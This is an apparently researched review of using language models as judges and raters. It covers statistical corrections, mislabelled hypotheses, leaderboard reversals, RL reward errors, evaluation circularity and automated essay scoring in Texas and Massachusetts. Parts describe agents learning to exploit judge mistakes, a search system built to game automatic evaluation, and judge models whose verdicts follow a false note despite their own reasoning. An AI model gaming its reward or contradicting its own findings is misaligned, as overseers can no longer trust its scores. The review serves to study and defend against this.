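Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on exam questions and on the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The savings factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly.

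The limit applies to yes-or-no ratings of randomly chosen items, and a better judge can exceed it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit to four. Better judges are most likely when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Dividing the items into groups before sampling might also help, but it rarely raised the saving above two in Dorner and colleagues' tests with leading models.

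Later work suggests that using a judge may not reduce the number of human ratings needed. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction gives a better estimate than using the same human ratings directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbots met this condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

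Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 41 to 49 votes per pair for calibration. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The best corrections gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so using the judges brought no visible gain.

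Before paying for a large run, a team can have both people and the judge rate a small random sample, calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings, and estimate how many human ratings the judge would save. If the judge would reduce the number of human ratings needed by a factor of only 1.1, the simulated ratings are probably not worth the extra complication.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

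Researchers often use ratings to test a hypothesis, for example whether Conservative election manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. If a model mislabels the two parties' texts at different rates, it can create a false difference or hide a real one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one from the reference labels, most of which came from people.

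| Result with model labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the reference shows none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the reference shows | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a real difference but in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o was the best of the 18 models, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small one, was the worst. Random labels would have produced a risk of 53%.

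Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. One combination of model and prompt scored 0.96 out of 1 on a common accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. High agreement among the human raters didn't predict a low risk, and passing the Alternative Annotator Test didn't guarantee sound conclusions. A few errors concentrated in one group can change the result of a hypothesis test.

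Researchers can also cheat by choosing the model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

The study also tested 21 remedies that use human ratings. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%. With 100 human ratings and no model labels, the rate fell to around 10%. Two statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference also reduced false positives, and one brought them down to the intended 5%. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels did, partly because they widen the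 intervals to reflect the actual uncertainty, which makes a difference harder to establish.

Using 1,000 human ratings alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Using the model's confidence to choose which texts people should rate made little difference, so smarter sampling may not easily overcome the limit on savings. Using human ratings to pick the best model reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

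The 31% isn't an estimate of the error rate in published research. Baumann and colleagues treated the test result from the reference labels as correct, so a result that moved from just under the significance threshold to just over it counted as an error. Errors were most common near that threshold. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, since the risk fell as models became more capable. But the study removed texts on which the human raters disagreed, so it doesn't measure the risk on borderline items.

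Human ratings alone often did best, even though a well-tuned correction is mathematically guaranteed to do no worse in large samples. With a few hundred human ratings, a team can only roughly estimate the right weight for the simulated ratings, and the possible gain is often small.

### Totals when no single label is correct

Correcting by sensitivity and specificity makes sense only if every reply is truly safe or truly unsafe. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters don't disagree, or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. The missed-pill reply doesn't fit this assumption.

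Nakamura and colleagues propose *ambiguity-aware bounds* for such cases. The lower bound counts all ambiguous items as negative, and the upper bound counts them all as positive. If 6% of replies are clearly unsafe, 84% are clearly safe and 10% are ambiguous, the unsafe rate lies between 6% and 16%.

A team can estimate the share of ambiguous replies by having people review only some of them. Several models rate every reply, and the team uses their disagreement as a provisional measure of ambiguity. People then judge a random subset, marking a reply as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second reasonable answer. The team corrects the provisional measure by the average difference between it and the human judgments on that subset, as in prediction-powered inference. If the models disagree on 13% of all replies, and this measure is 3 percentage points too high on the subset, the estimated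 ambiguous share is 10%.

More human ratings would narrow the 2.2-point margin of error in the worked example, but not the 10-point gap between these bounds. Both bounds are defensible under the current rules, so only clearer rules can close the gap. Each bound also needs its own margin of error, because the human-rated subset has sampling error.

The basic bounds still depend on the clear items being labeled correctly. They are also too narrow if reviewers overlook ambiguous items, so Nakamura and colleagues advise marking items as ambiguous when in doubt. When much of the material is ambiguous, the bounds may be too wide to use. A range of 5% to 70%, for example, is mainly a sign that the question needs rewriting.

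A team that wants to know how many people would object can often avoid the problem by changing what it estimates. Prediction-powered inference works for any numerical rating, so the team can use the share of raters who chose "unsafe" as the human rating for each reply. The missed-pill reply then counts as 0.4 instead of 0, and the corrected total estimates the average share of people who would call a reply unsafe. This approach suits real differences of opinion, but the bounds are better when the rule itself can be read in more than one way.

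### Reporting a corrected total

Fiedler offers a checklist for publishing results from judge models. A report should state whether the figure is corrected, by which method and with how many human ratings, and whether those ratings were of the same model's output. It should give an interval and state which sources of uncertainty it covers. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and a comparison of two models should show how much J differs between them. If J is low or differs a lot, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

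For the worked example, a report could read:

> One judge model (name, version) labelled 12.5% of 10,000 replies unsafe. People rated another 400 replies, chosen at random from the same chatbot and month. After correction by prediction-powered inference, an estimated 10% of replies are unsafe (95% interval 7.8% to 12.2%). The interval accounts for the sampling of replies in both sets. On the 400 replies, the judge correctly labelled 80% of the unsafe ones (±12 points) and 95% of the safe ones (±2 points).

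The 12-point margin on sensitivity is wide because the sample contained only 40 unsafe replies. Anyone who wants to use the judge to find unsafe replies, not just count them, needs human ratings of many more unsafe replies.

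## How rating errors become wrong rankings, models and grades

Correcting a total fixes one published number, but many decisions rely on the raw ratings. Leaderboards use them to rank AI systems, developers use them as training rewards, and states put them on students' exam reports. An error that does little harm in one of these uses can do a lot in another.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose a judge model decides whether two AI systems completed each task they attempted. System A is better, but the judge makes different mistakes when grading each system.

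| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 66% |
| Successes the judge misses | 10% | 5% |
| Failures the judge passes | 5% | 25% |
| Reported success rate | 64.5% | 71.2% |

The reported rates add the successes the judge recognises to the failures it passes:

A: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 64.5%

B: 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 71.2%

System A is 4 points better than system B, but the leaderboard shows B ahead by 6.7 points. The judge rates 91.5% of A's attempts and 88.2% of B's correctly, so its accuracy gives little sign that the ranking is wrong. With 1,000 attempts by each system, the margin of error on the gap is about 4 points, so B's lead would be statistically significant on a standard test.

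A judge with the same error rates on two systems can't reverse their order, as long as it passes successes more often than failures. If its error rates on B matched those on A, B would score 61.1%, and A's lead would only shrink from 4 points to 3.4. But when systems are close, a small difference in error rates is enough to reverse them. In the example, B overtakes A once the judge passes more than about 5.3% of B's failures.

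A judge's error rates differ between systems when one system's failures look more like successes, for example because a chatbot writes its wrong answers fluently. In Fiedler's exam-question test, the judge was much worse at marking one model than the other.

### Leaderboards for phone agents

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much errors by LLM judges change a leaderboard's rankings. They recorded 931 attempts by four AI agents to carry out tasks on Android phones, such as finding the nearest car park. Two to four graduate students marked each attempt as a success or failure. Any two agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

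The researchers then ran 30 judges on the recordings, combining six judging methods with five models. The judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the attempts. To see how these errors affected rankings, Wang and colleagues compared 24 entries, each made up of one agent on one of six sets of tasks. Differences in judge accuracy shifted entries by up to 13 places. But the most accurate judge put the entries in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Most entries had only 20 to 50 attempts, so even the human ranking of closely placed entries is uncertain.

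Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different rankings. The error rates below follow from the published results.

| | Lenient judge (Qwen2.5-VL) | Strict judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| Successes missed | 2% | 33% |
| Failures passed | 40% | 7% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Average error in an entry's success rate | 17 points | 15 points |

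The lenient judge gave a much better ranking, although its success rates were slightly further off. This is probably because its leniency raised most entries by similar amounts. The two judges also used different methods, so the table isn't a comparison of Qwen with Claude.

The study also contains a real example of unequal error rates. One judge built on GPT-5-mini passed 37.5% of the failed attempts by an agent that also ran on GPT-5-mini, compared with 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Some of this gap probably arose because the agent's failures were harder to spot, not from favouritism, since judges from other companies were also more lenient towards it. After allowing for that, the gap was 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 21.

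Even so, the judge overstated the agent's success rate by only 4.6 points, within the range of 1.8 to 5.1 for the other three. The agent failed 22% of its attempts, so the judge had few failures it could wrongly pass. If it had passed the same share of failures for an agent that failed 70% of the time, it would have added about 26 points to that agent's success rate, before subtracting any successes it marked as failures.

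### Why passing failures does more harm in training

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. When a judge supplies the rewards, the system doesn't learn from successes the judge misses, and it becomes more likely to repeat failures the judge wrongly accepts.

One of the phone tasks was to create a note containing a given text. An agent typed the text but never saved the file, and judges passed the attempt because the text was on the screen. Suppose an agent tries this task eight times. It saves the note twice, leaves it unsaved three times and makes no progress three times. The training method Wang and colleagues used makes an attempt more likely if its reward (1 or 0) is above the average reward for the eight attempts, and less likely if it is below. The table shows the total difference from that average for each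 kind of attempt, leaving out a rescaling step that doesn't change the signs.

| Judge | Saved (2) | Unsaved (3) | Got nowhere (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | +1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Misses one saved note | +0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Passes all unsaved notes | +0.75 | +1.125 | −1.875 |

If the judge misses one of the two saved notes, training still pushes the agent towards saving, but half as strongly. If it misses both, no attempt earns a reward and the agent learns nothing from the task. Passing unsaved notes is worse, because training then pushes the agent more towards leaving the note unsaved than towards saving it. The agent's success rate according to the judge can keep rising as it leaves more notes unsaved.

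Missed successes can do harm too. If a judge always rejects one valid but unusual way of completing a task, training will make the agent stop using it.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on real training. They trained four copies of the same small agent on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks that a program can check. That program rewarded one copy, and a different judge model rewarded each of the other three. The program then graded all four. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates and cover 205 attempts that people had marked.

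| Source of rewards | Successes missed, of 78 | Failures passed, of 127 | Easy tasks, best result | All tasks, best result | All tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 10 | 1 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 11 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 4 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 18 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained on more accurate rewards performed better. GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 errors, but GPT-5.2 marked far fewer failed attempts as successes, and the agent trained on its rewards had a best result 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks. This is consistent with passing a failure doing more harm than failing a success.

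This evidence is weak, though. The two agents tied on the full set of tasks by the end of training, and each source had only one training run, so chance could explain a gap this small. GPT-5-mini also passed more failed attempts than GPT-5.2 and still produced a better agent, so overall accuracy matters too. For now, the reasoning above supports the view that false passes are the worse error more strongly than this experiment does.

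### When the same judge builds and grades a system

In the phone experiment, the checking program had an advantage because it also graded the results. Using one source both to build a system and to grade it is called *circularity*. Circularity is a much bigger problem when the source is a judge model that can make mistakes.

Researchers have studied circularity most closely in search. Raters label how relevant each document is to a query, and a search system scores well if it lists the relevant documents first. Judge models now supply many of these labels. Developers can also use a judge model inside a search system to sort its results, because judging relevance and ranking results are nearly the same task.

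Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured what happens when a judge also ranks the search results it evaluates. They took 60 leading systems from a 2024 contest at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They compared the human ranking of these systems with one from UMBRELA, an openly available tool that prompts a language model for relevance labels. They then sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's labels and repeated the comparison. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

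| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 original systems | 0.84 | 8% |
| The same 60, sorted by UMBRELA | 0.63 | 18% |
| The top 20 of those | 0.44 | about 28% |

After the sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels, which suggests almost no room for improvement. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

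Sorting by UMBRELA also improved the systems when measured by human labels, so developers have good reason to do it. But UMBRELA's scores then greatly exaggerate how good the systems have become.

This was a severe test, because the systems received the exact labels that would later grade them. The sorting probably also made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any judge to rank. But circularity has affected a real contest entry. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a system that two researchers designed to exploit automatic evaluation and submitted to a contest. It ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels.

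Balog and colleagues also ran a test on older TREC data. They compared search systems that use language models with an "oracle" that sorted documents by their human labels. By those labels, the oracle scored 0.89 and the best model-based system 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle scored 0.86 and the model-based system 0.95.

Balog and colleagues interpret the reversal as bias towards model-based systems. Such bias is probably part of the explanation, but their human standard is circular too, because the oracle had access to the same labels used to grade it. Grading it with labels from a second group of people would have been fairer. A preference for AI-written text doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers had another Gemini model rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, the judge didn't rate the rewritten versions as more relevant.

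### The evidence that model-made rankings work

People who favour model-made labels can cite the same TREC contest. Before the sorting, UMBRELA and people put 92% of the pairs in the same order. According to Balog and colleagues, the contest's organisers also found no obvious benefit from having people edit the model's labels. Microsoft has used models alongside expert raters for its Bing search engine since late 2022. It found that the models matched feedback from real searchers substantially better than hired outside raters did.

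This is good evidence that a judge model can rank a varied group of systems built without it, but it doesn't show that the judge can pick the best of a few strong systems, which is what developers usually need. Overall agreement is easier to reach when the group includes weak systems, because almost any judge will put those at the bottom.

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that a judge's success can make it unreliable over time, through what she calls a "co-adaptation spiral":

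1. Researchers test a judge on existing systems, few of which use judge models, and find that it agrees with people.
2. Developers add similar judges to their systems, which really do improve.
3. The judge now has to grade systems that resemble it, and the earlier test no longer applies.
4. Developers and researchers adopt worse systems because the judge scores them highly.

The TREC experiment supports the third step. The fourth is a prediction, since Dietz doesn't document a case of a worse system winning wide adoption this way. She doubts that technical fixes will last, because developers can build hidden labels, varied prompts or panels of judges into their systems too. She proposes collecting new human ratings of current systems in every evaluation round.

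### When the rating is a student's grade

Rating errors can cancel out in a leaderboard average, but on a school exam they still leave individual students with the wrong grade. Several American states score essays with automated engines. Developers train these engines on essays that people have already scored, to predict the score a person would give. Most of the engines are not chatbots, so the cases below show what can happen when software replaces human graders, but not how well current language models grade.

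In the summer of 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state exam didn't match their essays. A district official reread three of the essays and found that one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third was 0 out of 7 when it should have been 6. The state traced the errors to a temporary technical fault that had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The contractor rescored the affected essays.

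The error rate was only 0.2%, and the state already had people score 10% of the essays as a check. If those essays were chosen at random, about 140 of the 75,000 would have had faulty scores, too few to change the average agreement between the engine and people by much. An alert for every large gap between the two scores, such as a 0 against a 6, would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

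According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the 10% check applies to grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay.

### Which essays go to people

Other states have people score the essays that an engine is most likely to get wrong. In Texas, an engine first scores every written response in English on STAAR, the state's standardised test (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023). People then score at least 25% of these responses, including unusual ones and those the engine scored with low confidence, often because they fell between two scores. The person's score replaces the engine's. People score all the Spanish-language responses.

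Texas also tests the engine on each question before using it. The engine must agree with human raters as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must be distributed similarly to theirs. This is close to a replacement test, with the distribution check as a useful addition.

New Jersey introduced a new test in 2026 with similar rules. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the engine flags "unusual" or "borderline" answers, and that the contractor expects people to score about 25% of responses. In New Hampshire, people usually score 15% to 25%. But Gibson's *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* reports that the state had people score every essay in 2024 because the engine had no training on its new writing prompts. This is a sensible precaution, since an engine's test results on old questions may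 not apply to new ones.

As with any escalation rule, a fault like the one in Massachusetts will escape if the engine assigns the wrong score with high confidence.

### What the Texas rescoring shows

Texas schools and parents can ask for a person to rescore an essay. Dallas has asked for many rescores, and the results have become the best-known evidence against the automated scoring engine. The figures come from News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and, for 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

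| Requests | Number | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| All of Texas, 2025 (reviews unfinished) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% |

These figures don't establish that the engine gets a third of essays wrong. A review request costs $50 if the score stays the same, so districts submit essays whose scores look too low. The state also never lowers a score on review, so the results show disagreement only when the reviewed score is higher.

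Suppose two equally good human scorers disagree on 30% of essays, and the second gives the higher score on half of those. A second reading of 1,000 random essays would then raise 150 scores and, under the Texas rule, lower none. If a district picked out 100 of those 150 and submitted them with 200 essays whose scores would not rise, a third of its requests would succeed. That is close to Dallas's 35%, so a similar rate could arise without any fault in the engine.

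The 2026 results allow a better test of whether the engine raises more false alarms than people. The engine had originally given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given 42%. Engines give about three quarters of all scores in Texas. If the essays that schools submitted had the same mix, about 16% of the submitted engine scores went up, compared with about 35% of the human ones. The engine's rate would be higher only if it had scored fewer than 58% of the submitted essays.

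This shows that much of the problem comes from how hard essays are to score consistently, whoever scores them. It doesn't prove that the engine is better than people, because the mix of requests may have differed, and people receive the borderline and unusual essays, on which a second reader is more likely to disagree.

The third-grade results are harder to explain away. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale, which is too much for an ordinary borderline disagreement and suggests a specific fault in the original scoring. About 70% of third-grade requests across Texas also succeeded, though careful selection could produce a rate that high.

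The number of zeros is weaker evidence. WFAA, a Dallas television station, reported that the share of the city's fifth graders who got a zero on the essay rose from 25% to 49% in a year. The superintendent said the only other change was the computer scorer. But Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, told a court that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. Having people rescore a random sample of the zeros would help settle the question.

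The court rejected the districts' case in July 2025. It reasoned that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is a fair objection to treating each raised score as a machine error, but it applies equally to treating the engine's score as correct.

Some corrections involve answers that the engine didn't grade. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit after experts reviewed short typed answers of this kind and accepted, for example, "ferst" for "first".

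Texas officials point out that the raised scores are a tiny share of all tests. In 2025 they were about 6,200 of more than 3 million, or 0.2%. That share isn't an error rate, because nobody had reviewed most of the other scores in the same way. A fair estimate of the error rate needs a random sample of essays, each scored independently by two people, and has to count score changes in both directions.

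Score corrections at one Dallas high school moved seven students from failing their English exam to passing it, which spared some of them a remedial class. Enough corrections can also change a school's rating. The Austin Chronicle reported that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores in December 2025 after the district requested rescoring, and that some rose by a full letter grade.

### A safeguard for each decision

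For a ranking, people should rate a random sample of attempts by every system being compared, so that the team can estimate the judge's error rates on each one. In the opening example, about 330 of A's attempts and 300 of B's would include roughly 100 failures each. That is enough to distinguish a judge that passes 5% of failures from one that passes 25%. The team can then correct each system's score using the judge's error rates on that system.

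Confirming a lead as small as A's 4 points with human ratings alone would take about 1,000 attempts by each system, or fewer if both attempt the same tasks. A team that can't rate enough attempts should report a tie.

The judge that supplies training rewards should not also supply the final evaluation. A second judge from another company is useful during development, but it may share many of the first one's errors. The final evaluation therefore also needs new tasks, with human ratings that play no part in training or in choosing the model. If the system's success keeps rising by the reward judge's ratings but stalls by human ratings, the system is probably learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

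A stricter reward rule can reduce false passes but miss more real successes. When Wang and colleagues combined six GPT-5-mini judges, requiring five votes for a success instead of three cut the share of failures that passed from about 12% to 4%. It also raised the share of successes that were missed from 7% to 33%, and by a rough calculation overall accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. They didn't train an agent with either rule, so a team would have to test whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

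Students need a right to have a person rescore their work. They can use it only if they know that software graded the essay and can see the essay beside its score, as the teacher in Lowell could. The principal of the Dallas high school said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the $50 fee for rescoring. New Jersey's largest teachers' union wants a person to check the writing of every student who fails, which would also help students who don't know that they can appeal.

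Protecting students from a lower score on appeal is reasonable, because otherwise many would be afraid to ask. But the rule also inflates the averages of districts that can afford to submit thousands of essays. For school ratings, a state should have people rescore a random sample of essays from every school and count both increases and decreases. This is much cheaper than returning to human scoring for everyone, which Texas officials estimate would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

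## Keeping human checks effective once the simulated rater is in use

Most of the safeguards so far need people to rate escalated items, random samples or disputed grades. These checks lose their value through *overreliance*, trusting a simulated rater more than its tested performance justifies. A reviewer may accept the score on the screen without judging the item, and an organisation may stop collecting human ratings because agreement with the simulated rater was high when last measured.

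### Reviewers who see the model's label

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a review of how education researchers label data, warns that people may adopt a model's label uncritically. It cites an experiment in which people labeled text with no help, with a model's label, or with the label and an explanation. Megagon Labs, whose researchers worked on the experiment, reports that more help made people more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference.

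This is a particular problem for escalation, because the items sent to people are the ones the model is most likely to have mislabeled.

Judgments of opinion and meaning seem especially easy to sway. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

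| | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's score against the human labels (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last two rows compare no suggestions with plain text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so it appeared to improve only because the human labels changed. A team that built its reference sample this way would greatly overrate the model, even though a person had reviewed every label. The dataset would also support a different conclusion about New Yorkers, because a rare reason for getting vaccinated had become one of the most common.

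The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although answering an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

Some of the added labels may have been improvements, since people choosing from 20 themes are likely to miss some that apply. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, a model found examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. But once everyone has seen the model's labels, nobody can tell which added labels corrected omissions and which ones people accepted only because the model suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues tested only crowdworkers, and experts may be harder to influence.

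In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people classify news excerpts as left, centre or right, then showed them a GPT model's label and explanation and let them change their answers. People's agreement with the reference label, which was based on the publisher's political leaning, fell from 26% to 18% when the model's label differed from it and rose from 68% to 76% when the two matched. People became more confident in both cases.

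The 26% suggests that many of the excerpts were hard to classify, or that the publisher's leaning was a poor guide to them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model influenced people than that it made them wrong. The odds that people changed their answers were about three times as high with longer explanations as with one-sentence ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used visual puzzles, explanations didn't help people notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was about 34% both before and after they read the explanation.

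### Which errors reviewers miss

The largest of these experiments used a task with right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors in those figures.

| Planted error | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
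| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can't show how many errors people would have made without one. The 31% may therefore reflect difficult rules more than trust in AI. Either way, reviewers missed most of the errors that took some understanding to notice, and a simulated rater's worst errors are often like this. Someone checking the rating of the missed-pill reply would easily notice a score outside the allowed range, but might not notice that a "safe" rating ignored which medicine the user takes.

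Offering a bonus to the most accurate reviewers didn't help, though the bonus was only £0.75. Requiring people to enter the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy didn't suffer. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. A team should therefore avoid having only AI enthusiasts check scores, and should make rejecting a score take about as much effort as accepting it.

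### Organisations that stop checking

To an organisation, overreliance usually looks like a sensible saving. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) had two people and a model label each of 1,000 job advertisements for whether it asked for collaboration and communication skills. They conclude that future projects could limit human work to periodic audits and the borderline cases a model flags.

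This plan is more careful than many because it keeps the audits. But on the 500 machine-learning jobs, the two people agreed with each other at kappas of 0.97 and 0.91 on the two skills, while the models chosen for the work reached only about 0.7 with either person. Later changes to the prompts may have narrowed the gap. Only an audit can reveal a model's high-confidence error on an advertisement, so the plan's safety depends on the size and frequency of the audits.

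Thomas and colleagues recommend using agreement to diagnose where raters differ, not as a threshold a dataset must pass once. An organisation that relies on an old agreement figure may learn of a fault only by luck, as Massachusetts did when a teacher noticed that essays didn't match their scores. If it has also let its human raters go, it has nobody to take over when the fault is found.

### Earlier verdicts also sway judge models

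Teams sometimes give a judge model the result of an earlier check, such as a reviewer's note or a cheaper model's verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when that result is wrong. They used four judge models that could inspect an AI agent's work by running code, querying databases and opening files. Each judge rated the work without a note, then again with a note in which a "domain expert" had reached the opposite verdict.

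The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 database rows had moved correctly but still failed the agent. Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. Stating that there was a fault had much more effect than asking the judge to check for one.

More investigation didn't solve the problem for the two Claude models. Their verdicts changed more often when they investigated for longer, and in 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the written reasoning reached the right conclusion but the verdict followed the note.

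One remedy is to tell the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that it shouldn't defer to them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, how often a note overturned a correct verdict then fell from 18% to 5%, but how often a note corrected a wrong verdict also fell, from 30% to 12%.

The instruction's value depends on how good the notes are. The table shows the net change in correct verdicts, compared with showing no note, when the judge and an earlier reviewer disagree on 100 items. It assumes the rates above.

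| Items on which the earlier reviewer is right | Note shown | Note shown, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | −8.4 | −1.6 |
| 42 of 100 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| 60 of 100 | +10.8 | +5.2 |

The instruction helps when the reviewer is right in fewer than about 42% of disagreements and hurts above that. Teams rarely know in advance how often the reviewer is right, so it's usually better to leave the note out, let the judge rate the item alone, and send disagreements between the judge and the reviewer to a person. This keeps the useful information in the note without letting it change the judge's verdict.

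The same applies to the source labels that a team keeps with its ratings, which belong in the records and not in the judge's prompt. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that two judge models favoured answers marked as an expert's over those marked as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers marked as a language model's lower still.

### Rating before seeing the score

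The most direct way to protect human reviewers' independence is to hide the model's score until they have rated the item. The software saves their first rating so that nobody can overwrite it, then shows them the model's score. *WhoSaidIt* used this order, which let its annotators use the model to catch things they had missed while preserving their independent judgments.

Audits and reference samples should use the saved first rating. Participants in the news experiment also answered before they saw the model's label, yet their final answers moved towards it. If a reviewer changes a rating after seeing the model's score, the team should store the new one separately as an assisted rating. If the first rating differs from the model's, a second person can decide between them without knowing which one came from the model.

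Blind rating can take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checking a model's emotion labels took about 50% longer when the labels were hidden, and agreement was only slightly lower. The annotators reviewed only 40 texts with the labels showing, so this is weak evidence that showing them is harmless. A team can measure how much seeing the model's score influences its own reviewers by hiding the score on a random half of the items. If reviewers match the model on 85% of items when they see its score and on 70% when they don't, seeing the score accounts for about 15 points of the agreement.

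### Planting errors and tracking overrides

Some reviewers have to see the simulated rater's score because their job is to correct it. To find out whether they are still checking, a team can take items on which several people clearly agreed, attach wrong scores, and mix them into the queue. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

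The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the model made on the reference sample. In the emissions experiment, a team that planted only mistyped numbers would have measured an 82% catch rate and never learned that reviewers missed most of the errors that broke the rules. Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, but not which ones. The team has to restore the correct scores before anyone uses the data.

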